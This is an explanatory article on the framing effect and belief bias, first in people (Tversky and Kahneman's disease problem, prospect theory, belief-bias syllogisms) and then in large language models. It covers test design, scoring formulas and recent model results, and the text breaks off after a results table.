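# The Framing Effect and Belief Bias in Large Language Models

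## The framing effect and belief bias in people

The framing effect and belief bias are two cognitive biases, meaning systematic departures of judgment from a stated norm. People show a framing effect when they change their answer because the same facts are described in different words. They show belief bias when they judge whether a conclusion follows from an argument by whether they find the conclusion believable. Psychologists have studied belief bias since at least the 1920s and framing since about 1980. More recently, researchers have tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for both biases.

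The framing effect and belief bias violate different kinds of norms. The framing effect violates consistency, which requires the same choice when the same options are described in equivalent ways. Someone who always gambles or always plays safe is consistent, so experimenters can detect a framing effect only by comparing answers to two wordings. Belief bias violates a norm of logic, which is that whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on the form of the argument, not on whether the conclusion is believable. Each question about whether a conclusion follows therefore has a right answer, and a single reply can be wrong without being compared to another.

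### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of framing is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked the students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease from Asia, which experts expected to kill 600 people, and had to choose between two programs to combat it.

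One group of 152 students chose between two programs described in terms of lives saved. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved." Program B offered a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 probability of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B.

Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D had a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, and 78% chose the gamble.

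Programs A and C are the same program, since if 200 of the 600 live then 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. All four leave 200 survivors on average, so the expected outcome doesn't favor the safe option or the risky one, and either preference is defensible. Switching between them when only the wording has changed violates the norm. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

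A simple measure of the effect is the framing gap, which is the share of people who choose the safe option under gain wording minus the share who choose it under loss wording. Here that is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means the wording made no difference on average, and a negative gap means the effect was reversed. Each student saw only one version, so the gap is a difference between groups and doesn't show which individuals would have switched options if the wording had changed.

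Tversky and Kahneman compared the norm that preferences should not depend on framing to judging the heights of mountains. If one peak looks taller than another from the valley and shorter from the ridge, at least one impression must be wrong, even if the viewer cannot find out which. They did not call every preference reversal caused by framing irrational, because exploring alternative descriptions takes effort and people may sensibly act on the one in front of them. Others have since disputed at length whether all such reversals are irrational.

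### How prospect theory explains it

In expected utility theory, the usual economic model of risky choice, a person assigns a value to each final outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Someone who chooses this way and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, because the two pairs have the same final outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replace stated probabilities with decision weights. A gamble that yields $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ with probability $q$ is worth $w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)$, where $v(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$ and $w(p)$ is the decision weight for probability $p$.

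The value curve $v$ is S-shaped and steeper for losses than for gains. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so the step from a gain of 10 dollars to one of 20 feels larger than the step from 110 to 120. The flattening makes people averse to risk when they face gains, because a gamble's bigger prize doesn't feel proportionally bigger. When they face losses, it makes them seek risk.

In the disease problem, the wording sets the reference point. "Saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each one as a loss. This difference is enough to reverse the choice under the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* gives this curve, in which a gain of $x$ is worth $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ is worth $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$. Leaving decision weights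 aside, saving 200 lives for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the safe option has the higher value. For losses, 400 certain deaths are worth about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths about −418, so the gamble has the higher value. The reversal comes from the bend in the curve, not from loss aversion (losses weighing more than equal gains), because the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 scales both loss options equally. Decision weights strengthen the effect. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight compared with certainty, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more painful.

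This explanation is probably incomplete. In the original problem, the safe option states only part of its outcome (200 saved, with no mention of the other 400), while the gamble states both of its possible results. The systematic review describes a 2001 experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which the safe option mentioned both the 200 saved and the 400 dead, and the framing effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a study of 81 variants of the task in samples of 906 and 521 people, starts from the observation that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options carry positive information, negative information or both. So the 50-point gap likely reflects both people's attitudes to gains and losses and their response to what a description leaves out.

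### Kinds of framing, and the size of the effect

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which a sure option and a gamble are both worded as gains or both as losses. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) distinguished it from two other kinds of framing that researchers had tended to group with it.

In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one property of something positively or negatively and asks people to rate it. In the usual example, people rate ground beef as tastier when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat. A plausible explanation is that "lean" brings pleasant associations to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. Prospect theory's account of risk explains little here because people aren't choosing whether to take a risk.

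Studies of goal framing test whether people are more persuaded to do something by the benefits of doing it or by the drawbacks of not doing it. A leaflet on breast screening might stress that women who attend have a better chance of finding a tumor, or that women who stay away have a worse one. According to the systematic review, the evidence is strong and consistent for risky choice framing, thinner but mostly positive for attribute framing, and inconsistent for goal framing.

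The average risky-choice effect in people is smaller than the 1981 figure. The review cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) of more than 40 studies modeled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a framing gap of 22 percentage points.

Newer data suggest an effect of similar size or a little larger. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, reran the problem as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They dropped the word "Asian" and replaced the United States with each sample's country. The effect size was $d = 0.60$, where $d$ is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By the review's conversion, this is equivalent to moving a rate from 36% to 64%. The review also cites a survey of more than 100,000 people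 in 49 countries with almost the same result.

*Online panels in social science research* gives raw percentages for people recruited online. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 73.7% chose the safe option under gain wording and 41.0% under loss wording, a gap of about 33 points. The gap was about 27 points among participants from another panel who had passed an attention screen. Roughly a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen the problem before, but the size of the effect did not depend on whether they had.

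A reasonable human benchmark for problems of this type is therefore a gap of 20 to 35 points. Comparing a language model only with the 1981 students sets the benchmark too high.

### Syllogisms and belief bias

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that relate three classes of things. Each statement relates two of the classes in one of four ways: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. The argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Describing one possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

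Validity is easy to confuse with truth. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True* gives an example about William James, a founder of American psychology: all psychological scientists do empirical research, James did empirical research, so James was a psychological scientist. Every statement in it is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises would also be true if James had been a chemist. The argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false.

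Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. Early experiments on it had various defects, and by around 1980 some psychologists suspected that people's errors came from misreading the premises. People might take "all A are B" to mean that all B are also A, then reason correctly from the wrong premises. To rule this out, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same thing when A and B are swapped.

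Three experiments tested students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Most of the students read each pair of premises inside a short prose passage and judged whether a conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. Separate raters had scored the conclusions for believability from 1 to 7. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" averaged 6.25, and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" averaged 2.81.

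Evans and colleagues crossed validity with believability to get four kinds of problem. The table shows the cigarette version of each, shortened. The percentages are the share of students who accepted the conclusion, with all topics combined.

| Kind of problem | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 (24 people) | Exp. 2 (64 people) | Exp. 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
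| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

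In the valid, believable problem, some addictive things are cheap and no cigarette is cheap, so those cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. If the conclusion is changed to "some cigarettes are not addictive", it no longer follows from the same premises, because every cigarette could be both expensive and addictive while some other addictive product is cheap.

Students responded to logic, accepting more valid conclusions than invalid ones overall in every experiment. Belief also had a large influence, especially when the argument was invalid. Students accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, by 24 to 46 points on valid problems and by 53 to 84 points on invalid ones. In the first experiment, they accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

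The asymmetry was weaker in the third experiment and just missed statistical significance. The instructions in that experiment stressed that students should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. Students still showed belief bias, which makes it hard to attribute the bias to confusion about the task.

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, gives two main explanations for why belief matters more for invalid arguments. On the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. On the misinterpreted necessity account, people don't fully understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises of these invalid problems neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, and people who see no contradiction may rely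 on belief.

Evans and colleagues also suggested that their materials could explain the asymmetry. The believable conclusions scored near the top of the rating scale, but the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below its middle, so people may have been more inclined to accept the former than to reject the latter. They couldn't settle the matter with their data, and later critics have argued that part of the asymmetry comes from the way researchers score acceptance rates.

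### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists explain both biases with a dual-process account, which divides thinking into two types. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive. System 2 is slow and effortful, and can follow rules such as those of logic. When the conclusion of a syllogism sounds true, people intuitively accept it, but they may then check whether it follows from the premises and change their answer. In the disease problem, "saved" sounds good immediately, and working out that 400 people still die takes a further step.

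The account has several versions. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* defends one in which belief-based and logical processing run in parallel, and a person who notices a conflict between them needs time to resolve it. In other versions, deliberation begins only after intuition has supplied an answer. All of them predict that more deliberation reduces bias, which is the prediction that matters most for later experiments on language models.

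There is decent support in the case of belief bias. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate on syllogisms where validity and believability conflicted, as expected if the conflict takes work to resolve. In an experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), people who had to answer quickly showed more belief bias.

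Evans and colleagues had gathered more direct evidence in 1983 by asking some students to think aloud. On valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, students who mentioned only the conclusion answered in line with their beliefs 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who went from the premises to the conclusion. On invalid problems with believable conclusions, the two groups wrongly accepted the conclusion 73% and 54% of the time, so deliberation reduced the bias but much of it remained.

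The case is weaker for framing. The systematic review cites experiments in which time pressure enlarged the framing effect and forced deliberation shrank it, but it reports no consistent link between people's thinking styles and their susceptibility. Deliberation is also likely to help less with framing because a careful reader of the disease problem sees only one wording, and nothing in it looks inconsistent, whereas a syllogism contains everything needed to find the right answer. To escape the framing effect, the reader has to think of the other description, and Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are normally unaware of such alternatives.

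### Some terms for language models

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A user or experimenter supplies the starting text, called the prompt. In experiments on these biases, the prompt typically contains a disease problem or a syllogism, plus instructions on how to answer.

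The software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability of picking it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers and A scores one point higher, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and practically always at 0.1. A low temperature can therefore turn a slight preference into near unanimity. Researchers often send the same prompt many times and count the answers, a method called repeated sampling. The resulting percentages look like those from a human experiment, but they describe the spread of one model's answers rather than differences between people.

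After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on requests and suitable replies, which is called instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model tends to answer directly unless the prompt tells it to reason. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought, and a user can ask for them with a phrase such as "think step by step". Reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked, because their developers have trained them to do so, largely on problems with checkable answers.

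Direct answers can be compared to System 1 and chains of thought to System 2. This is only an analogy, but researchers can test it. If it holds, a model that reasons before answering should show less belief bias than one that answers at once, and perhaps a smaller framing gap.

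## How a framing test for a language model works

To test a language model for a framing effect, a researcher writes one scenario in two equivalent wordings, sends each wording to the model many times, and compares the answers. The design is the same as in the disease problem, except that repeated runs of one model replace the two groups of students. It's easy to collect thousands of answers this way, but harder to rule out other tendencies of the model that can mimic or hide a framing effect.

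### Running the test

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses a close variant of the disease problem, in which an outbreak threatens 600 people and the numbers are the same as Tversky and Kahneman's. With the safe program, 200 people will be saved for certain in the gain wording, and 400 people will die for certain in the loss wording. The prompt describes the model as a participant in a decision-making study and instructs it to reply with only "A" or "B".

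For each run, the software opens a new conversation, sends one wording and records the letter the model answers with. Each run needs a new conversation because the model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation. If the gain version and the model's answer to it were still there when the loss version was sent, they could make the second answer more like the first. Chandramouli and Gernand ran each version of each scenario 30 times in each condition, translated the letters into safe and risky choices, and compared the share of safe choices under the two wordings.

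The temperature setting also affects the size of the measured gap. Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1, at which the share of safe answers reflects the probability the model gives to each option. At temperature 0, the model picks the more probable option nearly every time, however small the difference. A fall in the probability of the safe option from 51% under gain wording to 49% under loss wording would therefore produce a gap of nearly 100 points, while a fall from 95% to 55% would produce none. Results at temperature 0 are still relevant to people who use a model at that setting, but the size of the gap on a single scenario is a poor measure of how much the wording shifts those probabilities.

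### Ruling out other explanations

Many models favor an option because of its position in the list. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that the order of two gambles strongly influenced models without training in reasoning. If a researcher always lists the safe option first under gain wording and second under loss wording, a model that prefers whatever comes first will appear to have a large framing effect. Randomizing the order on every run spreads this preference evenly over both wordings but doesn't remove it. A model that always answers "A" will still have a framing gap of about zero, so the answers are worth checking separately for each order.

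Differences between topics can also look like framing. In Chandramouli and Gernand's original four scenarios, the outbreak and a threatened reserve fund appeared only as gains, while a storm and a wildfire appeared only as losses. A model that chooses the risky option more often for city equipment than for human lives would show a gap on this set even if wording had no effect. The researchers therefore added a version of each scenario with the same facts in the opposite frame, so that every topic appeared as both a gain and a loss. They also tested 198 students, but only on the original four scenarios and always with the gains first. Students who had read little extra information chose the safe option 69% of the time for gains and 49% for losses, but the results don't show how much of this difference comes from topic, order or wording.

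Mirrored items help only if they count as much as the originals in the analysis. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario but did not paraphrase the mirrored ones, so pooling all the runs gave the originals three times the weight. In one condition, GPT-4o's gap was about 9 points with equal weights and 5 points in the pooled data.

Paraphrases keep the numbers, the options and the frame but change the rest of the wording, which guards against results that depend on one particular sentence. When the model saw only the scenario, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points between the original wording and its paraphrases, depending on the model. A gap measured on one wording is therefore weak evidence about the model in general. An average over many scenarios may be steadier. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style in *Same Probabilities,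 Different Advice*, the share of recommendations that changed with the frame fell only from 36.8% to 34.2%.

Someone also has to check that the two frames are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues had two people review all 240 scenarios to confirm that each pair stated complementary probabilities of the same outcome, and that neither version made the consequences sound more severe in some other way.

Finally, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured this by sending each prompt three times. Two answers to the same conversational prompt differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite frames differed in 34.3%. Readers need the 7.1% baseline to tell how much of the 34.3% is due to framing and how much is ordinary randomness.

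### Ways to score the answers

The framing gap is the simplest score:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{gain}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{loss})$$

The gap can be positive or negative, so opposite effects cancel when a researcher averages over scenarios. A model with a gap of +30 points on one scenario and −30 on another averages zero, even though the wording affected its choices on both. The gap is also a poor measure of sensitivity to wording when a model has a very strong preference. If a model picks the safe option every time under both wordings, the wording may have no influence, or too little to overcome the preference.

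Ge and colleagues avoid the cancellation by taking absolute values. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the model picks one option, chosen in advance as the reference. Their frame consistency is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \left| p(\text{gain}) - \bigl(1 - p(\text{loss})\bigr) \right|$$

where $X$ is the set of contexts, such as different gambles and different orders. A score of 1 means perfect consistency.

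The loss term is probably flipped because the loss version turns every payoff into a loss of the same size. Take a choice between a 70% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 60 dollars. Someone who only wants the highest expected payoff takes the gamble, which is worth 70 dollars on average. If both options become losses, the gamble loses 70 dollars on average and the sure option loses 60, so the same person takes the sure option. Consistency therefore means choosing the gamble in the gain frame and rejecting it in the loss frame. With the gamble as the reference, $p(\text{gain}) = 1$ and $p(\text{loss}) = 0$, and flipping the loss term makes the difference zero.

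With this construction, the formula assumes that a consistent chooser is neutral about risk, as is the payoff maximizer that Ge and colleagues use as a standard of comparison. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the sure option both times would score 0, although those choices are consistent. The formula would also be wrong for the disease problem, where the safe program is the same in both frames. Tversky and Kahneman's students chose it 72% of the time in the gain frame and 22% in the loss frame, and the flipped formula would give them a nearly perfect score of 0.94. For such problems, the right difference is $|p(\text{gain}) - p(\text{loss})|$.

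Because the score uses absolute values, random variation always counts as inconsistency. Ge and colleagues ran each prompt 10 times. With that many runs, if a model's true probability is 50% in both frames, the two observed shares will still differ by about 18 points on average, which gives a consistency of 0.82. This was probably not a serious problem in their study, because most of the models had clear preferences and raising the number of runs to 50 made little difference. The score also doesn't show the direction of the effect.

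Both scores assume a choice between two options, but a model giving advice can also decline to commit. Zhang and colleagues let models recommend an action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". For each pair of frames, they recorded whether the recommendation changed and whether it reversed between yes and no. Over 6,644 comparisons, recommendations changed in 32.4% and reversed in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were moves into or out of "uncertain". Both rates are needed, because the reversal rate alone would suggest that framing hardly matters, and the 32.4% alone could be misread as a third of the advice reversing. Neither rate shows the direction of the changes, and a model that always answered "uncertain" would score perfectly on both.

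For answers on a numerical scale, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses a signed shift:

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{treatment}} - \text{mean}_{\text{control}}}{n - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points on the scale, and the treatment version contains the wording or other feature that should bias the answer. The factor $k$ is +1 if that feature would raise people's answers and −1 if it would lower them, so a positive $s$ means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's would. If the mean answer on a 7-point scale rises from 4.0 to 5.2 and people's answers would also rise, $s = 1.2/6 = 0.2$. Dividing by $n - 1$ makes scales of different lengths comparable.

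Positive and negative values of $s$ can cancel when averaged across items, as they can for the gap, so Kraishan also reports the magnitude $|s|$, which has the same problem with noise as frame consistency. Because $s$ compares only means, it does not detect changes in the spread of answers. For example, $s$ is zero for a model that always answers 4 under one wording and splits evenly between 1 and 7 under the other.

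### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the outbreak problem 100 times under each wording, with the order of the options randomized, and chooses the safe program 80 times under gain wording and 60 times under loss wording. The framing gap is then 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

With 100 runs per frame, some of this could be luck. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

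or 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 8 to 32 points. Chandramouli and Gernand use a method by Newcombe that is more reliable when shares are close to 0% or 100%. Here it gives nearly the same answer, about 7 to 32. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be pure chance.

They also set a threshold of 10 points for a gap that matters in practice. They call a model "swayed" if its gap is at least 10 points in either direction and the interval excludes zero, and "within threshold" if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. Any other result is inconclusive. The invented model is swayed. Showing that a model is within threshold takes more data. If a model chose the safe option exactly half the time under both frames, the interval after 100 runs per frame would extend almost 14 points on either side of zero. Bringing it inside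 the threshold would take nearly 200 runs per frame.

A model's answers can vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. If it chooses the safe option 80% of the time under gain wording and 60% under loss wording, two runs will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time under gain wording and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% under loss wording, an average of 40%. A run under gain wording will differ from a run under loss wording 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. A researcher who asked once under each wording and counted changed answers would report 44%, when 40% would have occurred with no change of wording.

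The 4-point excess is much smaller than the 20-point gap because, for a choice between two options, the excess disagreement always equals the square of the gap (0.2² = 0.04). Disagreement rates are therefore a poor way to detect moderate framing effects in a model whose answers vary a lot, and the gap is the better measure. When models rarely contradict themselves, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, the effect is clear with either measure.

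The interval covers only the variation expected from rerunning the same prompts, not differences between scenarios, and more runs don't change that. Suppose the model's gaps on five scenarios were 60, 40, 10, 0 and −10 points. The average is again 20, but if the five scenarios are treated as a sample of all scenarios of this type, the 95% interval runs from about −16 to 56. For this reason, Kraishan, who made 12,350 calls to seven models, treats the scenario as the unit of evidence. The study has only five scenarios for each bias, so the tests for a single bias rest on five independent observations, regardless of the number of calls.

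### Tests with and without a right answer

In the outbreak problem, both programs save 200 people on average, so neither choice is wrong. In some scenarios, the gamble's average is uncertain. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a wildfire that threatens 600 hectares. One option saves 200 hectares for certain, while the gamble has a 10% to 50% chance of saving all 600, which means it saves between 60 and 300 on average. Such a test can only show that a model's choices depend on wording. A low score doesn't mean the model's advice is bad, and a model with a gap of zero may still give consistently poor advice.

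A researcher can give a choice between two gambles a right answer by making one better on average, but that answer is right only for someone who wants to maximize expected payoff. A numeric comparison has a right answer without that assumption. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of short word problems about two people and asked models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. They then added one of these three words to the prompt, for example by asking whether one of the people had spent more. The added word doesn't change the arithmetic, so any pull toward it produces errors.

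The test measures the directional error of each answer $y$, which is the number of times the model wrongly answers $y$ divided by the number of problems for which $y$ is wrong. The correct answer is "more" in 87 of the 300 problems, so "more" is wrong in the other 213. A model that answered "more" in 64 of those 213 would have a directional error of about 30% for "more".

This score also needs a baseline. With no added word, the six models tested (all from 2025 or earlier) already had directional errors toward "more" of 26% to 93%. Only the increase above this level is evidence of framing. Some of the prompts also add information instead of just rewording the question. For example, "Person A often spends more" describes someone's habits, which are irrelevant to the sum. Errors on these prompts may reflect distraction more than framing.

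### Is a framing effect an error?

Calling a framing effect a bias assumes description invariance, the norm that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman considered this norm basic to any theory of rational choice. Some critics say the descriptions aren't equivalent as people read them, some say the choice of words carries information, and some say a rational person may have no settled preference to violate. Each criticism applies differently to a language model than to a person.

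The psychologist David Mandel argues that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On this reading, the safe program leaves between 200 and 600 survivors under gain wording. Under loss wording, "400 people will die" becomes "at least 400", which leaves between none and 200 survivors. The safe program is therefore better under gain wording, and it is sensible to switch programs when the wording changes. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes a 2014 experiment that asked people how they had read the number in a similar problem. Of the participants, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". Only those who read it as "at least" showed a framing effect.

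However, people reported their interpretation after they had chosen, so some may have picked the one that justified their choice. Adding the word "exactly" is a more direct test. In Mandel's data, this cut the gap from 32 points to 16, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant with about 38 people per group. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with the word included.

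Another test is to describe the safe option in full, mentioning both the people saved and the people not saved. Earlier experiments, including one that Kühberger published in 1995, had typically found that this removes the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tried it with a much larger sample, as part of a study of 1,697 American adults. With the standard descriptions, 23.8% chose the gamble under gain wording and 47.5% under loss wording. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap shrank from 24 points to 10. Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half of the usual effect in people, whether because of "at least" readings or for some other reason.

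Human text contains many sentences in which a number means "at least", and a model trained on it may well have learned to interpret numbers that way. If so, part of the model's framing gap reflects its interpretation of an ambiguous sentence rather than an inconsistent preference. Chandramouli and Gernand note this possibility for their own outbreak problem, where one version mentions only the people saved and the other only the people who die. As with human subjects, researchers can address this by rerunning the test with complete descriptions and treating only the remaining gap as a possible violation of the norm.

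Speakers don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from their wording. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence, where each description implies the other, from information equivalence, where a listener also can't learn anything relevant from which one the speaker uses. On their view, only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision.

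*Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if only one side of the die was black, and 36% did so if five sides were. People mention what is more common than they expected, so a listener can use Bayes' rule to infer which die was rolled. If both dice are equally likely at the start, hearing "black three times out of six" raises the probability that black was the rare color to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. Hearing the same result described in terms of white lowers it to about 21%. Similarly, a patient whose doctor quotes a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate has some reason to suspect that the treatment is worse than the alternatives.

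This is a good defense of many attribute framing effects, such as the one for lean and fat beef. It is much weaker for the disease problem, because both programs appear in the same frame. Even if a speaker's use of "saved" reveals something, it's unclear why that should favor the safe program over the gamble, and Sher and McKenzie wrote that they didn't know whether it does. Nearly two decades later, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) still describes the relevance of leaked information to risky choice as not well established.

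Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can learn regularities in how people choose their words. If treatments described by their death rates do tend to be worse, a model has to learn that pattern to predict text well. This matters most for tests like Zhang and colleagues', in which a model judges a single action described by its chance of success or of failure. A more cautious answer to "a 40% chance of failing" could reflect a reasonable inference about the situation or about the worries of the person asking. A researcher could test this by telling the model that a coin flip decided the wording. If the model uses that information, any difference between its answers to the two wordings that came from such an inference should shrink.

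McKenzie and colleagues also argue that a rational person can lack a preference. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between 10 and 20 dollars, with no exact price at which buying it stops being worthwhile. If neither of two options is better by a person's own values, it isn't a mistake for their choice to change with the wording. They add that when two options have equal expected value, as in the disease problem, a risk-neutral person is exactly indifferent and may choose either for any reason. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* also denies that description invariance is a general norm of rationality. It criticizes the argument that framing effects show people's stated preferences to be unreliable and so justify policies that steer their choices.

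Kahneman and Tversky replied that people who notice their own inconsistency want to get rid of it. The evidence for this is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which 47% to 69% of the people who showed the effect on the disease problem said afterward that the two versions deserved the same answer. In their own newer experiment, people who had switched answers between the frames rated doing so as somewhat reasonable on average.

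For a language model, the missing-preference argument is hard to dismiss, since a model may have no settled view about outbreaks or reserve funds. A large framing gap on gambles of equal value would then be evidence that the model has no stable preference between them, rather than that it is violating one. Kraishan avoids this question by defining bias as any sensitivity to a feature of the prompt that should be irrelevant to the choice, without judging whether either answer is good. This definition is enough for most practical purposes. If two patients with the same odds get different advice because one wrote "60% chance of success" and the other "40% chance of failure", that is a problem for the patients even if the model had no stable preference to violate.

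## What framing tests have found

Researchers were testing GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for framing effects before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave it pairs of problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used to develop prospect theory. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes over gambles with slightly higher average payoffs.

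*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) tested GPT-3 on the disease problem. At odds close to the original one in three, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time when the wording was about saving people and 60.0% when it was about deaths. That gap of about 49 points nearly matches the 50-point gap among the students in 1981. But GPT-3 may well have seen this famous problem and its usual answers in training. Across all the odds in the experiment, the gap averaged 29 points.

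### A safe option or a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand ran a modern version of this test in November 2026. They collected 11,519 choices from six models across their four scenarios. All six models answered directly.

When shown only the scenario, all six models chose the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people do. This framing gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording and 5% to 70% of the time under loss wording, so most of the difference between models comes from how they respond to loss wording.

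Five of these gaps are larger than the 20 to 35 points typical of people, though the comparison is rough. A group of people includes some who always choose the safe option and some who always gamble, which shrinks the group's gap. Repeated runs of one model share the same tendencies, so a change of wording can change nearly all of their answers at once.

The researchers also tested whether the gap shrinks when a model knows more about the options. They wrote seven information cards for each scenario, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card has a line about each option. On the timing card for the outbreak, for example, the safe program takes effect immediately and the gamble about two weeks later. A model first saw the names of the cards, selected some to read, up to a limit of two, three or four, and then chose an option. The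 models almost always selected as many cards as they could, most often those about the worst case and reliability.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards (gain / loss) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
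| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

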